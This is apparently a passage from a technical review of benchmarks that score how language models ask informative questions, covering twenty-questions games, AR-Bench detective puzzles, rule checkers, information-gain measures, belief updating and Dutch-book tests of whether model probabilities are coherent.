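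In free-form games, the answerer can flag an unclear question in its reply. Huang and colleagues' scoring instructions use "pass" for questions that are ambiguous, malformed, only partly true or dependent on context. The questioner loses a turn and learns that something was wrong with the question, but not what. In one failed game, Qwen3-4B-Thinking got repeated passes on questions about an object's material and origin. It kept asking similar questions and drifted towards the wrong object.

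Other benchmarks check a question before it is answered. In TurnBench, for example, the program asks the model to redo a malformed move. The format reminder that Zhang and colleagues wrote for this gives a required format that begins with "CHOICE" but an example that begins with "PROPOSAL". Unless the program accepts both, a model that copies the example makes another error, so the error count partly reflects the flawed prompt.

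A program can check a question's format, but not whether a freely worded question obeys a rule about content. *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, called the Checker, for this. The questioner has up to 50 turns to identify a physical object and may ask open questions such as "What colour is it?" The Checker classifies each question and sends it back for revision if it breaks the rules. It also rejects "What is the object?", which is short, clear and asks only one thing, but would end the game at once. In most of the experiments, separate instances of LLaMA-3.3 70B served as the questioner, the answerer and the Checker, so the Checker may share the questioner's misunderstandings.

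The penalty for an invalid move affects what a score means. GuessingGame and TurnBench let the questioner try again, whereas one illegal word loses the word-chaining game. A model that randomly breaks a rule on one move in 20 would break at least one rule in about 40% of ten-move games. It would lose those games under the strict rule, however well it reasoned, but might lose none of them if it could retry without penalty.

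Another approach is to grade atomicity after the fact. Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, do this in claim verification, where a model breaks a claim into smaller questions and answers them from a document. Nothing is hidden and no answerer replies, but the questions have to meet the same standard. A judge model checks five things:

- The text is an actual question.
- It has a single focus.
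- It has no conjunction that joins two parts of the claim.
- It has a yes/no answer or a specific factual one.
- It refers to people or things named in the claim.

The score is the share of checks passed, which the team found more robust than asking the judge for a mark from 0 to 10. "Is it a mammal and can it fly?" would fail the second and third checks and score 0.6 if it passed the rest. The team multiplies this score by two others, for whether the document can answer the question and whether the model's answer is correct. A compound question with a correct answer therefore keeps more than half its credit, so the penalty is milder than a ban. A guessing game would need a different fifth check, because the game has no claim to refer to.

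### Several questions in one message, or one at a time

A compound question gets one answer about two things. A questioner can also put several atomic questions in one message and get a separate answer to each. These answers are clear, but the questioner has to choose the later questions before seeing the earlier answers.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows why asking several questions at once can be inefficient. An animal that can swim is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, and three facts tell them apart: whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. A questioner that must ask everything at once needs all three questions. If it asks one at a time, a "yes" to gills identifies the shark, and a "no" to gills followed by a "no" to eggs identifies the dolphin. Only the penguin and the turtle require the question about feathers. If the four animals are equally likely, asking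 one question at a time takes an average of 2.25 questions instead of 3.

Such savings help explain why spreading the same number of questions over several turns often worked better in the logic and gene-regulation tasks.

The equation tasks are different because an early answer seldom helps the model choose its next question. If a bill is the number of apples times their price plus a delivery charge, the model needs all three numbers whatever the first one is. Spreading the questions out then has no benefit and gives the model more chances to stop too soon. If a model wrongly chose to answer instead of asking 10% of the time, it would ask for everything in 90% of problems when it made that choice once. It would do so in only 66% of problems when it had to choose before each of four questions.

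The August 2026 results show early stopping of this kind, but not always in the same models. The table covers problems with four missing quantities, in which the model can ask at most one question per turn. The extended version has longer chains of equations and more irrelevant quantities.

| Model | Collected enough, original version | Average turns | Collected enough, extended version | Average turns |
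|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 98.1% | 3.93 | 41.7% | 1.76 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 98.1% | 3.92 | 26.4% | 1.09 |
| gpt-oss-20B, medium effort | 69.3% | 2.77 | 82.1% | 3.33 |
| gpt-oss-120B, medium effort | 60.1% | 2.40 | 88.2% | 3.53 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.8% | 3.99 | 100% | 4.00 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98.0% | 3.93 | 98.8% | 3.96 |

On the extended version, both Qwen models were less accurate when limited to one question per turn than when they could ask for everything at once, and the loss grew with the number of missing quantities. GPT-5-mini's accuracy stayed stable and Gemini-3-Flash's changed little. The gpt-oss models stopped early more often on the original, easier version, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern.

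Huang and colleagues attribute the early stopping to models underestimating how much information is missing. The equation prompt may also contribute, because it lacks the warning about insufficient information found in the logic and gene-regulation prompts and includes a request for fewer turns where possible. When the team removed the warning from the other two tasks, the share of games in which the model collected enough facts fell by 14 percentage points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking in the logic task and for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking in the gene-regulation task. GPT-5-mini showed no measurable change in either task. These models differed in a similar way on the extended equation problems, so the exception may be due as much to the wording of the prompt as to asking one question at a time.

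### Three kinds of repetition

There are three kinds of redundant question, and each needs a different test. A questioner can repeat an earlier question word for word, rephrase one, or ask a new question whose answer already follows from the information it has.

A program can find exact repeats by comparing the text of the questions, or by comparing variable names if each question names one variable. Whether repeats lower a score depends on the metric. Huang and colleagues remove repeats before calculating coverage, the share of the needed facts that the model asked about. Their formula for query correctness, the share of all queries that name a needed fact, includes repeats. A model that needs two facts and asks for only one of them, four times, therefore has a coverage of 50% and a query correctness of 100%.

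Comparing text isn't enough to catch repeated questions, because two questions can mean the same thing with few words in common, such as "Can it fly?" and "Is it able to fly?" Roy Dipta and colleagues instead convert each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two embeddings have a similarity of 1, the maximum, when they point in the same direction. For each question after the first, they take its similarity to the closest earlier question. The model's penalty is the sum of these similarities divided by the number of questions. If the second of three questions has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, and the third has a similarity of 0.4 to the closer of the other two, the penalty is (0.9 + 0.4)/3, or 0.43. If the second question had a similarity of only 0.3, the penalty would be 0.23.

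This test could be unfair late in a guessing game, when the remaining candidates are similar and good questions therefore tend to be similar too. For example, "Is it bigger than a cat?" and "Is it bigger than a car?" have nearly the same wording, but the answer to one may not answer the other.

Hutson and colleagues used a coarser rule, which barred a model from repeating question types. Their Checker sorts questions into five types: attribute, function, location, category and direct guess. The rule raised LLaMA-3.3 70B's success rate from 39.4% to 80.0%. Fewer redundant questions may not account for all of the gain, because the rule also stops a model from naming one object after another, and direct guesses made up 22% of the questions in the study.

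A question is redundant if earlier answers already imply its answer. In the animal game, once the questioner knows that the target is a bird, asking whether it has feathers is redundant, even if no earlier question mentioned feathers. With a list of candidates, a program can detect such a question by checking whether the answer would be the same for every remaining candidate, in which case the expected information gain is zero.

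Without a list, a judge model can test whether an answer made any difference. Roy Dipta and colleagues have the judge reach a verdict from all the answers, and then again with one answer left out. A question scores 1 if the verdict is right with its answer and wrong without it, 0.5 if the verdict is right both times, 0 if it is wrong both times, and −1 if it is right only without the answer. The whole set gets the lowest of its questions' scores, so one redundant question among several necessary ones lowers the result to 0.5. Asking the judge to rate each question's relevance didn't work, because it gave about 0.9 to almost every question, including those only loosely connected to the claim.

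This test takes later answers into account, so it can mark a good question as redundant. In the game that ended with the penguin, the answers were that the animal is not a mammal, is a bird and cannot fly. The last two are enough to identify it, so the test would mark the mammal question as redundant. But when the questioner asked it, that question split the eight animals evenly, and no question could have done better. To find redundant questions fairly, a scorer has to use only the answers that came before each one. The test also fails when two questions supply the same essential fact. Removing either one leaves the verdict unchanged, so both look redundant, although the model needed one of them.

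MT-InfoSeek reports a related figure, the share of games in which a model kept asking questions after it had enough information to determine the target. In logic problems with one missing fact, GPT-5 did so in 58.5% of games and Gemini-3-Flash in 21.3%. When the task was to predict the final state of a gene network with one missing fact, the figures were 3.6% and 2.8%. The rate for the same model can therefore differ widely between tasks. This figure differs from a repetition rate because it counts games rather than questions, and it misses redundant questions asked before the model had enough information. Questions asked after that point may also bring new facts that the model doesn't need.

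### Vague and repeated questions in AR-Bench

Zhou and colleagues found that models often ask broad questions in the detective cases, such as whether a suspect noticed anything unusual. In a case that GPT-4o (a 2024 model) failed to solve, one suspect replied that everything had seemed normal. In a case that it solved, it asked a suspect whether she had touched or moved the murder weapon, a brass candlestick. She admitted that she might have knocked against it, which bears directly on who had access to the weapon.

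The examples don't separate good questions from bad ones as clearly as this suggests. In the failed case, another suspect was asked about anything unusual and mentioned a muffled conversation about a manuscript, which is at least a lead. In the solved case, the model also asked a suspect an equally broad question, what she had observed during her visit, and learned that she had not been there. A broad question may be a reasonable way to start if the questioner follows it up.

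An open question can also be precise. "What material is it made of?" has many possible answers, but each has a clear meaning. When Hutson and colleagues allowed LLaMA-3.3 70B to ask only open questions, its success rate rose from 39.4% to 97.4%. "Did you notice anything unusual?" is weak because the suspect decides what counts as unusual, so a "no" rules out almost nothing.

In one situation puzzle, a man watches the execution of someone who looks exactly like him, for a murder that the man himself committed. GPT-4o asked whether the man had intended his twin brother to be blamed and whether he had framed his twin brother, which are near-duplicates. A person can hope that someone else is blamed without arranging it, but a "yes" to the second question almost settles the first. Zhou and colleagues also found that models tended to ask about information already given in the puzzle. This is the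 implied kind of repetition, with the answer in the opening message instead of an earlier reply.

In the number game, models often repeated guesses that contained several wrong digits. In one failed game, GPT-4o was told after each of two guesses that three digits were in the right place and none were misplaced.

A questioner that changes one digit at a time never repeats a guess, but it learns less per turn than one that is willing to make a guess it knows is wrong. Suppose the questioner guesses 1957 and learns that exactly one digit is wrong and must be replaced by one of the six digits not in the guess. That leaves 24 candidates. Repeating 1957 would gain nothing. Changing only the last digit, to 1958, gains 1.46 bits on average. Changing the last two digits, to 1923, gains an average of 2.08 bits, even though 1923 cannot be the answer.

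Zhou and colleagues suggest that models become constrained by the questions and answers already in the conversation. Their examples fit this explanation but cannot show how common the problem is. Their error table counts missed evidence and misread feedback, but not repeated questions. The models' average progress slowed from 7.7 percentage points between rounds 5 and 10 to 2.5 between rounds 20 and 25. Repetition would produce such a slowdown, but so would running out of easy clues.

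## Measuring how informative a question is

A win rate can't show which questions were good, because each game has many questions and only one result. Counting questions adds detail only for games the questioner won, because, as Hutson and colleagues point out, every lost game runs to the turn limit. In their GuessingGame benchmark, LLaMA-3.3 70B averaged 23.3 questions in the games it won, but that average leaves out the 61% it lost. A model that wins only easy games can therefore look faster than one that also wins hard ones.

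To score each question separately, researchers need a set of possibilities and a way to tell how an answer changes it. Their methods differ mainly in where the possibilities come from.

### Counting how a question splits a known list

When the full list of candidates is known, a question's informativeness can be calculated from the correct answer for each candidate. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024) is an early example of this approach. Each of its training games had eight candidates, four from each of two categories such as birds and weapons. Llama 2-Chat 7B labelled every candidate yes or no for each question, and the team calculated the expected information gain from the number of candidates with each label.

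The team noted several weaknesses in this measure. Some questions have no clear yes-or-no answer, such as whether a dinosaur is living. The calculation treats all remaining candidates as equally likely, although the model may favour some. It also assumes that the questioner remembers which candidates earlier answers ruled out. In one test with 29 candidates, training on high-scoring questions raised the model's win rate from 17.2% to 31.0%, but the average expected information gain in the games it won fell from 0.31 to 0.28 bits.

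Pedrozo and colleagues score what an answer achieved instead of what the question promised. In their January 2026 Guess My City study, a model called the Pruner removes the cities that each answer excludes. The gain is then

gain = log₂(cities before / cities after)

Narrowing 40 cities to 10 gives 2 bits of information, but a lucky guess can give all 5.32 bits at once. To even out luck, each questioner played every city three times, for 120 games per set-up. Qwen3-8B answered the questions and removed the cities each answer ruled out. Questioners played with and without step-by-step reasoning, and with the remaining cities visible or hidden.

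| Questioner | Reasoning | Wins, list visible | Bits per turn, visible | Wins, list hidden | Bits per turn, hidden | Total bits, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 100% | 0.64 | 81% | 0.35 | 5.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on language games | No | 100% | 0.63 | 78% | 0.40 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 77% | 0.42 | 8% | 0.17 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 100% | 0.65 | 94% | 0.41 | 5.32 |
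| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | No | 100% | 0.70 | 10% | 0.14 | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Yes | 100% | 0.78 | 93% | 0.42 | 5.11 |

The Qwen3-8B comparison is the cleanest because the team switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas the two 30B models are separately trained versions. Scores were higher with reasoning in both comparisons, especially when the list was hidden. But Llama-3.1-8B won 81% of the hidden-list games without reasoning, so something else must explain the Qwen models' very low scores.

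Without reasoning and without the list, Qwen3-8B won only 8% of its games, but its total gain was 4.95 of the 5.32 bits. The missing 0.37 bits correspond to about 1.3 cities left at the end of a typical game. Its questions had therefore ruled out nearly all the other cities, yet it seldom named the right one. The prompt may partly explain this. It instructs the questioner to avoid questions that reveal the specific target, but the game ends only when the questioner names the city, so a model that takes the instruction literally cannot win.

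This also affects the gain per turn. If a questioner narrows the list to one city by turn 15 but keeps asking until turn 30, the last 15 turns add no information and halve its average gain. The figure of 0.17 bits may therefore reflect a failure to finish as much as poor questions. In a won game, the list always shrinks from 40 cities to one, so the gain per turn depends only on the number of turns. The measure is most useful for lost games and for comparing turns within a game.

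The team also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract questions that the reasoning models had considered but not asked, then calculated how much information each would have gained. With the list visible, the best question considered on each turn would have gained an average of 1.40 bits for the 30B model and 1.11 bits for the 8B model. Both figures exceed 1 bit, the limit on a yes/no question's expected gain, because the team scored each question by its true answer, so a lucky guess could count as the best question. The models chose the best question on only 19% to 36% of turns, partly because they could not know the answers in advance.

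### Building a stand-in for an open list

When the target could be almost anything, there is no complete list of candidates, so Huang and colleagues score the Twenty Questions games in MT-InfoSeek against a stand-in pool. The pool for their "common" set has 405 candidates: 116 animals, 71 places, 92 foods and 126 objects. The questioner never sees this pool. After the game, an examiner model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, labels every candidate "yes", "no" or "pass" for every question, which comes to 8,100 labels for a 20-question game.

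The calculation starts with equal probabilities and updates them after each answer, with the allowance for wrong answers described earlier. For each question, it divides the expected gain by the entropy at that point:

normalised gain = expected information gain / current entropy

The result is the share of the remaining uncertainty that the question should remove. With eight equally likely animals, the remaining uncertainty is 3 bits. A question that splits them evenly between yes and no should remove 0.84 bits after the allowance for errors, which is a share of 0.28. If the answer is a clear yes for four animals and a "pass" for the other four, the question should remove only 0.44 bits, a share of 0.15.

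Huang and colleagues normalise the gains because less uncertainty remains late in the game, which makes raw gains hard to compare. But after the division, a question that splits the candidates evenly scores about 0.10 when 405 remain and 0.84 when two remain, although it is equally effective both times. A model's average therefore depends partly on how far its games progressed.

The pool can also be missing some targets. The "things" set has 200 targets but only 188 candidates, so if the targets are all different, at least 12 are not in the pool. In games with those targets, the belief can never converge on the right answer, however good the questions are.

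To check the measure, the team compared it with human judgement. They took 200 positions from games on the common set, between turns 2 and 8. For each one, they paired a question from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking with one that GPT-5-mini wrote from the same history. An annotator saw the pool, the history and the two questions in random order, and chose the question that would better narrow the possibilities. The annotator didn't know the target, the scores or which model wrote which question.

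The annotator preferred the higher-scoring question in 153 of the 200 pairs (76.5%), compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 86.5% when the annotator was most confident and about 71% otherwise. Agreement was 72.3% for pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.05, 86.5% for differences of 0.05 to 0.10, and 81.3% for differences of 0.10 to 0.15.

This is good evidence that the measure tracks something people recognise, but the test was fairly easy. The team left out pairs with nearly equal scores and tested no positions after turn 8, when the remaining candidates are hardest to tell apart. The annotator judged the questions against the same pool that the formula used, so the study can't show whether the pool is representative. Because there was only one annotator, it also can't show how often two people would agree.

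### Two measures without a list of likely answers

Because GuessingGame allows open questions, the answers don't simply divide a list in two. Hutson and colleagues instead track a belief about concepts, such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance". After each answer, an interpreter model, Gemini, names up to five concepts and scores each between −1 and 1. A score of −0.8 for "plastic" becomes 0.8 for "not plastic". The belief starts empty, and each answer changes the weights as follows:

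new weight = old belief × e^score, or just e^score if the concept is new

Concepts that the interpreter doesn't mention keep their old weight. The program scales the weights so that they sum to one and drops weak concepts. The gain is the distance the belief has moved, which the team measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions:

gain = Σ new belief × log(new belief / old belief)

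In the team's example, the answer "It's shiny and metallic" leads to scores of 0.9 for metal, 0.7 for steel and 0.6 for aluminium, and the belief becomes 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. Anything made of steel is also made of metal, so these numbers are not probabilities of competing answers.

If a second answer only confirms that the object is metal, again with a score of 0.9, metal's share rises to 0.61 and the gain is 0.10. If the answer instead introduces "kitchen tool" with the same score, the new concept takes 71% of the belief before any weak concepts drop out, and the gain is about 19. The second gain is so much larger because the formula treats the old belief in a new concept as 10⁻¹² to avoid dividing by zero, and this arbitrary number largely determines the result. The measure therefore mostly records whether an answer introduced a new concept. A false answer can score as well as a true one,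 and "metallic" may count as new even if the interpreter earlier wrote "metal".

The other measure takes less computation. It uses ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday facts such as "a knife is sharp". A program uses embeddings to compare the answer with the concepts in the graph, then keeps every object linked to at least one concept whose similarity to the answer is 0.60 or more. The gain is the fall in entropy, so going from 800 objects to 100 is a gain of 3 bits.

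This method needs no interpreter, but it depends on what ConceptNet contains. If the graph doesn't link the hidden target to one of its actual properties, the program may discard the target and still record a gain. The program also matches the wording of the answer, so a bare "no" gives it very little to match, and 94% of the questions in ordinary play were yes/no questions.

### Does a higher score mean a shorter game?

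Hutson and colleagues tested both measures on games about 858 everyday objects, with LLaMA-3.3 70B as the questioner. They used a survival model, a statistical method for predicting how long something takes. When the average gain was one standard deviation higher, the expected game was 43% shorter for the concept measure and 19% shorter for the ConceptNet measure.

These are strong associations, but they don't show that better questions caused the shorter games. If the first few answers introduce most of the new concepts, gains are high early in every game and low later, so length alone gives a long game a low average. A hard object could also produce both vague answers and a long game.

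The stronger result may also be based on fewer games than it appears to be. The correlation between the concept measure and game length was −0.63, with a reported p-value of about 10⁻¹³. A correlation that strong across 858 games would give a far smaller p-value. The reported one fits a sample of roughly a hundred games. The team may have used a smaller sample because, by its own description, the measure takes a lot of compute.

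Two of the researchers and two volunteers also played 40 games each. The correlation between average gain and game length was even stronger in these games, at −0.95 for the researchers and −0.90 for the volunteers. The team suggests that the measure may capture informativeness in general and not just a model's own uncertainty. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear in human games if gains were high early in a game and low later.

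The results also depend heavily on the settings. On a separate sample of 40 games, the team varied how strongly each answer changed the belief and how readily weak concepts dropped out. The correlation with game length ranged from −0.78 to +0.74, and the team chose the settings that gave −0.78. It also tried seven similarity thresholds for the ConceptNet measure. Only 0.60 gave a statistically significant link to shorter games in the survival model, and the estimate had the opposite sign at two of the other thresholds. Because the sign can change with the settings, these measures need testing on a new game before anyone relies on them there.

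Comparing types of question avoids the problem with game length. Questions about attributes, such as size or material, had the highest average gain on both measures. Location questions had the lowest average gain on the concept measure but were above average on the ConceptNet measure. Direct guesses were above average on the concept measure but below average on the ConceptNet measure.

The team then limited LLaMA-3.3 70B to one type of question plus direct guesses. The model won 35.8% of games with attribute questions, 31.0% with questions about function and 18.4% with questions about location. The concept measure had ranked the three types in the same order, which is probably the best evidence in its favour. However, the team notes that the number of useful questions about where an object is found is limited. A player restricted to location may therefore lose because it runs out of questions,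 even if its first one was good.

### Counting the prepared questions that a dialogue has resolved

The key questions that Zhou and colleagues prepared for the stories in AR-Bench each cover a different part of the solution. After every round, Llama-3.1-405B judges which of them the dialogue can now answer:

score = key questions resolved / all key questions

If a case has ten key questions and the dialogue has resolved four, the score is 0.4. A question's value is the increase in score it produces, so one that resolves a fifth key question adds 0.1. After 25 rounds, GPT-4o, the best questioner in the 2025 study, had resolved 51.2% of the key questions in the detective cases and 44.0% in the situation puzzles. A count of correct verdicts wouldn't show how much of each story remained unresolved.

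This score works with free-prose answers and needs no probabilities, but it measures progress towards a prepared solution, which is not quite the same as information. All key questions count equally, even if one nearly identifies the murderer. A question that clears an innocent suspect, cutting five suspects to four, may score nothing if the list covers only the guilty one. If two questions each supply half of an important fact, only the second gets credit.

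The number game has no key questions, so Zhou and colleagues score each guess by its closeness to the hidden number. A digit in the right place earns a quarter of a point, and a correct digit in the wrong place earns an eighth. This scoring can favour the less informative guess. In the earlier example, the questioner has guessed 1957 and has one digit wrong. If the hidden number is 1952, repeating 1957 scores 0.75, while the far more informative 1923 scores 0.625.

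### Why the gains shrink late in a game

Huang and colleagues plotted the entropy left after each turn for six questioners, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash. Entropy fell quickly at first, but in most cases it levelled off as the remaining candidates became harder to tell apart.

The "pass" labels support this explanation. The team calculated the share of the belief on candidates for which the current question had no clear answer. For most models, this share grew as the game went on. In one failed game, Qwen3-4B-Thinking reached the right group of objects but couldn't distinguish the target from its neighbours, and several of its last questions received a "pass". In another, the target was best described by its function, but the model kept asking about materials and chemistry.

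Some levelling off is unavoidable, because entropy can't fall below zero. A perfect player would need about nine yes/no questions to identify one of 405 candidates, after which its entropy would stay at zero. But in the real games with GPT-5-mini as the answerer on the common set, the questioners finished with average entropies between 1.2 and 1.8. That is more than the uncertainty between two equally likely candidates, so a few well-chosen questions could still have helped.

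The same slowdown appears in very different games, and more turns alone don't seem to solve the problem. In Guess My City, the gain per turn dropped as the list of possible cities shrank, even for models that could see the list. In AR-Bench, Zhou and colleagues extended Llama-3.1-70B's games from 25 rounds to 100. Its progress score rose by 45.8% in the first 50 rounds and by only 6.7% in the next 50.

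### The question or the examiner's opinion of it

A question's information gain depends on which candidates were possible before it was asked. In Guess My City, asking whether the city has more than a million inhabitants gains nothing when measured against the list of 40 cities, because all of them do. But the question is reasonable for a questioner that can't see the list, since the answer rules out thousands of places. A score of zero therefore underrates the questioner's judgement.

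The labels also depend on judgment. The MT-InfoSeek examiner has to decide how every candidate would answer every question, and capable models sometimes disagree. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct the same 545 questions, the two models gave the same answer 93.4% of the time and differed mainly on borderline cases.

These differences matter when one model answers during the game and another labels the pool afterwards. If GPT-5-mini answers "yes" about the target but the examiner has labelled it "no", the calculation lowers the probability of the right answer. If each turn has an independent 6.6% chance of disagreement, about three quarters of 20-question games contain at least one. The belief can recover, but entropy may fall even while the belief moves away from the target, so low entropy does not show that the belief is correct.

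The results on the common set show how much the rankings can move. The team ran the games with two different answerers:

| Questioner | Normalised gain, GPT-5-mini answering | Games won | Normalised gain, Qwen3-30B answering | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.205 | 54.1% | 0.211 | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.203 | 42.3% | 0.225 | 39.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.177 | 47.7% | 0.168 | 45.9% |
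| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.167 | 27.9% | 0.154 | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B, medium effort | 0.156 | 17.1% | 0.178 | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.156 | 22.5% | 0.169 | 20.7% |

Gemini-3-Flash ranked third for question quality when GPT-5-mini answered, but fifth when Qwen answered, behind two models that won fewer than half as many games. The shift can't come entirely from the examiner's labels, because changing the answerer also changes the games: a different reply leads to a different next question. A cleaner test would keep the finished games and have a second examiner relabel the pool.

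Until someone does that, small differences in normalised gain are weak evidence of which model asks better questions. On the set of things, Gemini-3-Flash scored above GPT-5-mini with one answerer (0.205 against 0.183) and well below it with the other (0.199 against 0.249). Only GPT-5 was among the top two in all four combinations of answerer and target set.

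## Keeping and checking a belief over the candidates

Huang and colleagues calculated the entropy figures for MT-InfoSeek after each game from an examiner's labels, so the figures describe the belief that the answers justified. The questioner bases its next question on its own belief, which can be quite different. For example, a model that has wrongly ruled out birds will go on to ask questions about fish that are sensible given that mistake.

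In most of these benchmarks, the model keeps no explicit record of its belief, so each time it writes a question it has to work out from the dialogue which candidates are left. It may therefore interpret the third answer differently on turn 12 than it did on turn 4. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that such models' beliefs often drift from the true state of the problem, which leads to uninformative or repeated actions.

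The alternative is to write the belief down, either in words or in numbers. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) replaces the dialogue history with a short summary of what the model has discovered, which the model revises after each new observation. A person can easily check a summary like "a bird that probably can't fly", but any fact missing from it is lost because the history is gone. Entropy also can't be calculated from a word like "probably", whereas a score vector can be used directly in the formulas.

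### Getting numbers out of a model

The most direct way to get a score vector is to ask the model for one. In ProteinWorld, the protein task of Filbry and colleagues, the model receives a list of protein classes, a starting probability for each and the results of the experiments so far, and writes a new probability for each class. This method suits short, closed lists of candidates.

A second method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. Filbry and colleagues use it in Twenty Questions for models that answer without step-by-step reasoning. For each animal on the list, they ask the model whether it fits all the questions and answers so far, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the animal's compatibility score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. They then scale the scores to sum to one to form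 the belief. Models that reason step by step write out the two probabilities instead.

Word probabilities can depend on the order of the options. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) therefore ask each multiple-choice question several times, so that every option appears in every position. With four options, they ask four times and combine the readings to cancel out a bias towards the letter A. Rotation doesn't solve the more basic problem that the number is the probability of a word and only indirectly reflects the probability of a hypothesis. If a model's evidence makes it 70% likely that a trout fits the answers, "yes" is the better reply, and the model may give that word a probability close to 1 rather than 0.7.

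In a third method, a language model estimates likelihoods and a program uses them to compute the belief. A prompt in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives a judge model a list of candidates and a list of questions. For each pair of candidate and question, the judge estimates how likely the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe" would be if that candidate were the target, and the three numbers must sum to one. These are the likelihoods P(a | c) in Bayes' rule. The method takes more judgements, since 50 candidates and 20 questions make 1,000 pairs, but each judgement is simple and a person can check it.

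### Filtering and refilling an open list

When the target can be any animal, the list of candidates has to change during the game. Filbry and colleagues first ask the model for a varied list of 15 to 50 animals. After each answer, the model proposes new animals that fit every clue so far. It scores old and new animals against the whole history, and the program drops any that score below 0.2. The list keeps at most 100 animals.

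Suppose four animals score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after an answer. The program drops the last one, and the other three get probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The model then proposes another animal, which scores 0.6. This raises the total score to 2.4, so the probabilities become 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125 for the old animals and 0.25 for the new one. The leading animal has lost a quarter of its probability although no answer counted against it, and entropy has risen from 1.46 to 1.91 bits. A rise in entropy during such a game can therefore mean that the model has added a candidate it had previously left out.

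Scoring against the whole history means the new candidate is judged on the same evidence as the others. If the program had only multiplied the previous belief by the latest likelihood, the new candidate's probability would have started at zero and stayed there.

The cut-off of 0.2 can exclude plausible animals late in a game, because one score has to cover many answers. If an animal has a 70% chance of producing each of five answers, its chance of producing all five is 0.7⁵, or 0.17. A model that reported this product would put the animal below the cut-off, even though no single answer counts heavily against it.

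### Updating after one answer

Suppose four candidates, A to D, are equally likely. The correct answer to the next question is yes for A and B, no for C, and unclear (which an examiner would label "pass") for D. The answerer says "yes". The probability of that reply here is 0.9 if the correct answer is yes, 0.1 if it is no, and 0.5 if it is unclear.

| Candidate | Label | Before | Chance of "yes" | Product | After |
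|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.375 |
| B | Yes | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.375 |
| C | No | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| D | Pass | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.208 |

The products sum to 0.6, and dividing each by 0.6 gives the last column. Entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.72. This is a soft update, because every candidate keeps some probability. The MT-InfoSeek values of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.5 would give probabilities of 0.395 each for A and B, 0.008 for C and 0.202 for D.

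Hard elimination crosses C out, and it needs a separate rule for D. If D stays, A, B and D each have probability 1/3.

As in the penguin game, the two methods give different results when the first answer was wrong, which here means that C is the target. Suppose the second question has the answer "yes" only for C and D, the third has the answer "yes" only for C, and both are answered correctly. The soft belief then gives C a probability of 0.56 and D 0.31. Under hard elimination, the second answer leaves only D, and the third leaves an empty list. An empty list at least shows that something went wrong, but not which answer to distrust.

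In soft updating, the probabilities of all possible replies should sum to one for each candidate. They do in the example if the answerer can only say yes or no. In MT-InfoSeek it can also pass, and the values for an unclear candidate are 0.5 for "yes", 0.5 for "no" and 0.98 for "pass", which sum to 1.98. Huang and colleagues rescale these values when they forecast a question's gain, but their formula for updating the belief uses the raw values. After the "yes" in the example, D has a probability of 0.20 with the raw values and 0.12 with the rescaled ones, so unclear candidates are ruled out later than they would be under Bayes' rule.

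A reply of "pass" has a much larger effect. It multiplies the probability of D by 0.98 and those of the other three by 0.02, which raises D from 0.25 to 0.94 after normalization. This increase is too large because answerers and examiners disagree most on borderline cases. The belief is used only to score finished games, so the problem affects the entropy curves but not the win rates.

### Testing whether the numbers are probabilities

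A list of numbers between 0 and 1 need not follow the rules of probability. Filbry and colleagues tested for this with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. They treated each stated probability as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs. If someone gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5, buying both tickets costs 1.10, but exactly one of them pays, so the buyer loses 0.10 either way.

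The team took questions about future events from the ForecastBench benchmark and built ten scenarios for each of three probability rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to one. A narrower event can't be more likely than a wider one that includes it. Two wordings of the same event must get the same probability.

Gemini-2.5-Pro broke the second rule when the team asked about Nvidia's share price in separate conversations. It gave an 80% chance that the shares would close below $150 on some day in 2026, and a 90% chance that they would close below $140. A bettor using these prices would buy the $140 ticket for 0.90 and sell the $150 ticket for 0.80, starting 0.10 down. If the price closes below $140, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If it closes below $150 but never below $140, the bettor pays out another 1. If it never closes below $150, neither ticket pays.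 The bettor loses at least 0.10 in every case.

Such violations appeared in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule when each question had its own conversation. When the related questions followed one another in the same conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B, a 2026 open-weight model. It also fell markedly for the older Qwen-2.5-32B.

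Some of the failures in separate conversations are probably noise. The team sampled the replies with some randomness, so the same question could get 0.30 one time and 0.35 the next, and they counted every difference as a violation, however small. The drop in failures within a conversation is still large, and a simple explanation is that the model can see the number it just gave.

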